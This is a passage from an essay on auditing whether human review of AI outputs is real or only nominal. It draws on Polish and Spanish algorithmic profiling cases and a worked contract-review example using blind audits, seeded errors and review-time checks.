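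Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. Software calculated the profile from an interview, and the profile determined what help the person could get. The labour ministry presented the software as support for counsellors' decisions, and counsellors could change the profile. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Counsellors mentioned a lack of time and fear of their supervisors' reaction, and some thought the software was more objective than they were. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have specified in a statute what data it collected, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

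Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers answer a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers can overrule the software, but The New York Times reported in 2024, citing officials, that they accept its score about 95% of the time. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation gave the same figure in 2022. Spain's interior ministry defended the system, saying that killings are so rare that they are hard to predict, and that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women.

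Cigna's 1.2 seconds is strong evidence by itself, because nobody can read a medical file in that time. The Polish and Spanish figures are harder to interpret. Officers who change 5% of scores might be correcting most of the bad ones or changing good ones. Telling which requires an error rate, and there may be no agreed way to say which predictions of violence were wrong. The Polish counsellors' own explanations are better evidence that their review was nominal than the 0.58% override rate is.

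### Review time

Review times are the easiest thing to check because most software already records them. Suppose the AI now answers the assignment question for 2,000 contracts a year, and the company's lawyers approve a typical answer in 90 seconds. Reading a contract takes 40 minutes, so they did not work out those answers themselves. If the answers came without reasons, the lawyers can't have verified them any other way, except for the few that a text search settles.

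The time standard has to fit the kind of output. Ninety seconds is plenty to confirm a multiplication but too short even to check a cited clause, which takes four minutes. The company should time a few careful checks of each kind of output, then count how many approvals took less than half as long. An average can hide these rushed approvals because a few contracts left open over lunch will raise it.

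Total hours are harder to distort. Re-deriving 2,000 answers takes about 1,333 hours, so if the lawyers charged 100 hours to this work, they could have read at most 150 contracts (7.5%) in full, whatever the software recorded.

A short review time can rule out re-derivation, but a long one doesn't confirm it. A lawyer may leave the contract open while answering email, and will do so more often after learning that the company monitors review times. A short time also occasionally has an innocent explanation, as when a lawyer has read the contract on paper and then enters ten decisions at once. Logging whether the reviewer opened the original document helps distinguish these cases, although a reviewer can open a document without reading it carefully.

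Some reviews produce no timing data to examine. Baum and Laux distinguish a "gate", where nothing happens until a person approves, from a "switch", where the output takes effect unless a person intervenes. With a switch, the record is the same whether a reviewer studied a case and agreed or never looked at it. An organisation that uses a switch must have reviewers record which cases they examined, or rely entirely on the measures below.

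### Overrides compared with errors

To interpret the override rate, the company needs a *blind audit*. Experienced lawyers answer a random sample of the same questions themselves, without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. They then have to judge the AI's original answers, because judging only the final versions would miss the errors reviewers had corrected and make the AI look better than it is.

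Suppose the audit finds that 5% of the answers were wrong. Among 2,000 answers, about 100 were wrong. If the reviewers changed six answers in the whole year, then

catch rate ≤ overrides / (error rate × number of outputs) = 6 / 100 = 6%

The true figure is lower if any of the six changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. At least 94 wrong answers went through with a lawyer's approval.

The error rate is an estimate. If the lawyers audited 200 contracts and found ten errors, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 2.7% to 9%, or 55 to 179 errors in the year. Within that range, the review caught at most 11% of the errors. An audit of this size takes 133 hours. It is too small to measure the AI's accuracy precisely, but large enough to show that this review catches few errors.

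With an excellent AI, the same six overrides could be a sign of real review. If only 0.3% of its answers were wrong, there were about six errors in the year, and the reviewers may have caught them all. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That holds only if there were enough errors to find. If 20 outputs were wrong, a reviewer who catches half of errors would miss all 20 about once in a million times, while one who catches 10% would miss them all about once in eight.

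Override rates are also easy to inflate. If managers expect reviewers to change 5% of outputs, reviewers can get there by rewording a few sentences or reversing some borderline answers. The company should count only changes that alter the outcome, and have somebody check whether a sample of them were improvements.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that the company places among the ordinary outputs to see whether a reviewer catches it. Baum and Laux point out that a watchful overseer who finds nothing to correct leaves the output unchanged, but still matters because they would have stopped a bad one. Seeding an error tests whether the reviewer would actually do so.

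The company could take 60 old contracts on which lawyers have already settled the assignment question, attach a wrong answer to each, and mix them into the reviewers' queue over several months. Someone outside the review team would keep the list and withdraw each wrong answer before anybody acts on it. An error would count as caught only if the reviewer changes the answer or stops it, because a reviewer who doubts an answer but still passes it has not prevented the error.

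If the reviewers catch 24 of the 60, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. The company therefore can't tell whether its reviewers catch a third of all errors or half. Seeding four times as many errors would roughly halve the width of the interval.

The total can hide a much worse result. Suppose 30 of the errors wrongly report a restriction and 30 wrongly report that there is none.

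| Seeded error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports a restriction that does not exist | 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| AI misses a restriction | 3 of 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| All | 24 of 60 | 40% | 29% to 53% |

The reviewers miss nine out of ten errors of the second kind, which is the more harmful kind. An average across reviewers can mislead in the same way if one lawyer catches nearly everything and the others catch almost nothing. Sixty seeded errors split among six reviewers are too few to judge any one reviewer, but enough to show a gap that large.

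Reviewers can score well on seeded errors without being good at finding real ones. They may recognise a seeded case by its old date or odd formatting, or warn each other about it. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases confidential and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns the set can prepare for it. Reviewers could also catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, so the company also has to seed answers it knows are right and count how many of them the reviewers reject.

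Seeding can change how carefully reviewers work, which is what it is meant to measure, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes look harder for them. In this example, seeding adds 60 errors to about 100 real ones. If the AI made only ten errors a year, seeded errors would outnumber real ones by six to one. The company could spread the seeding over a longer period or continue it permanently. With permanent seeding, the extra vigilance would be a benefit, though it would probably fade if the seeding stopped.

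Seeded errors may also simply be easier. A person who invents a wrong answer tends to invent one that a person would notice, while the AI's own mistakes often involve the passages that people overlook too. Ghanem proposes a ratio that shows how much this matters:

ρ = share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss / share of seeded errors that they miss

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers find the AI's errors no harder to catch than anyone else's. In the examples above, reviewers missed at least 94% of the AI's own errors and 60% of the seeded ones, so ρ is at least 1.6. Even allowing for sampling error, they caught at most 11% of the real errors and at least 29% of the seeded ones, so chance can't explain the gap. Either the seeded errors were easier to catch or the reviewers had learned to spot them, so a company that has measured both catch rates should rely on the lower one.

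The best seeded errors are therefore mistakes that the same AI has made. The blind audit supplies some, but at a 5% error rate it finds only ten in every 200 contracts. Running the AI on old contracts with known answers can produce more without anyone reading more contracts. Where inserting a false case into live work is unsafe, as in a hospital, the organisation can test reviewers on past cases in a separate session, but the reviewers will then know it is a test.

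### Judgements recorded before the AI's answer

The measures so far show whether errors get through, but not whether reviewers missed them or noticed them and deferred to the AI. The company can test this by asking reviewers for an independent first judgement, which it may already do in routine reviews. On a random sample of cases, reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, then make a final decision. Ghanem suggests tracking how often reviewers record a judgement first and how often it differs from the AI's.

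Suppose the lawyers do this for 100 contracts and disagree with the AI on 14. After seeing the AI's answer, they switch to it in 13 cases and keep their own in one. Another lawyer then works through the 14 from scratch and finds that the lawyers' first answers were right in five, so they gave up at least four correct answers. In those cases they needed a reason to trust their own reading, or permission to act on it. More time to read would not have helped, because they had already read the contracts correctly.

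If reviewers never disagree with the AI, the AI may be very good, or the reviewers may have seen its answer elsewhere and copied it. Reviewers in a hurry can also enter the same first answer every time, which produces plenty of disagreement without any reading. Comparing the first answers with known correct ones reveals both copying and repetition, provided the sample includes some cases where the AI was wrong.

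This test takes 40 minutes per contract, so the company can apply it only to a sample, and the reviewers will know which cases are in it. It shows how well they review when they have to form an opinion, while the seeded errors show how well they review during normal work. A large difference between the two results suggests that the problem is workload or habit rather than skill.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest having operators justify important decisions in their own words. Writing a justification takes less effort than making a full first judgement, but a reviewer can paste the same sentence into every file or have an AI write it. A justification is better evidence of a real review if it has to name something an auditor can look up, such as the pages the reviewer read.

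### Authority and access to the original material

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that review can become nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The tests above measure the effect of these shortages but do not identify which one is responsible, so the company also has to look at reviewers' working conditions.

Written policies nearly always give reviewers the power to override, as Poland's rules did, so the company has to trace what happened after each override. If a manager reversed four of the six, or if rejecting an answer requires a form and a meeting while approving it takes one click, the reviewers have little authority. The company can also check whether reviewers who override often get worse ratings for speed than those who never do. Ghanem proposes that reviewers report to someone outside the team that builds or runs the AI, because that team has an interest in keeping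 overrides low.

An auditor can easily test whether a reviewer has access to the original material. The auditor picks some approved cases at random and asks the reviewer to open the material and point to what supports each answer. A lawyer who can't open the full contract from the review screen was probably judging whether the answer sounded plausible. The reviewer must also be able to see what the AI did not use. A counsellor who has only the answers the software scored can repeat its calculation but can't notice what it left out.

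Sometimes the reviewer's organization doesn't have the material needed to check an output. The CJEU noted that a lender generally lacks the information to explain a credit agency's score. Without it, even a conscientious bank employee can't check the score. They can either assess the applicant afresh from income and debts, which is re-derivation, or treat the score as correct.

Reviewers' competence needs a separate check, because someone who can't do the task unaided can't re-derive an answer. Ghanem recommends measuring how many seeded faults reviewers find without the AI's help, and scheduling regular unaided practice to maintain their skill. If reviewers find few faults unaided, the company would need to train or replace them, and giving them more time would achieve little.

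### A short audit

The following procedure combines these measures, with times for the same 2,000 contracts.

1. Before looking at any data, define what counts as an error and set the lowest acceptable catch rate for each kind, with a stricter limit for the kind that does more harm.
2. Compare the hours that reviewers spent with the hours that proper checking would take, and count the approvals that were too quick to involve a check.
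3. Have lawyers re-derive a random 200 of the AI's original answers blind (133 hours). Use the result to estimate the error rate, and see how many of the wrong answers the reviewers had changed.
4. Seed at least 30 errors of each kind over several months, along with answers known to be right, using the AI's own past mistakes where possible.
5. On a random 50 cases, have reviewers record their answer before they see the AI's (33 hours).
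6. Trace every override to its final outcome, and ask reviewers to show the original material for a few approved cases.
7. Repeat the seeding whenever the AI model, the reviewers or the workload changes, and leave both it and the blind audit to people who do not manage the review.

The two large items take about 166 hours, an eighth of the time needed to re-derive everything. A company that can't spend that long every year could start with the second step, which takes an afternoon. If the reviewers have far too few hours for the checks they are supposed to make, the company doesn't need the other steps to know that the review is nominal.

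To call the review real, the company needs evidence that a wrong output had a substantial chance of being changed. The lower end of the interval for the catch rate on seeded errors should be above the minimum set in the first step, both overall and for the most harmful kind of error alone. With a minimum of 50%, reviewers would have to catch at least 38 of 60 errors of that kind. In the blind audit, they should also have changed a similar share of the AI's own errors. Ten real errors are too few to establish this, so the company has to combine several audits. The reviewers' corrections must also have stayed in place, and reviewers must not have reached their catch rate by rejecting many right answers.

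Even together, signatures, training certificates, a written policy and the reviewers' own assurances don't show that a review is real. Neither does a good score on deliberately planted errors if reviewers miss the genuine ones.

By this standard the review in the example is nominal, since the reviewers catch at most 11% of the AI's real errors. It may still be worth keeping. If the company loses 6,000 minutes to each missed error, as assumed earlier, six good corrections save 36,000 minutes a year, while approving 2,000 answers at 90 seconds each takes 3,000 minutes. But the company should not tell a buyer, a supplier or a court that its lawyers have verified the contracts.
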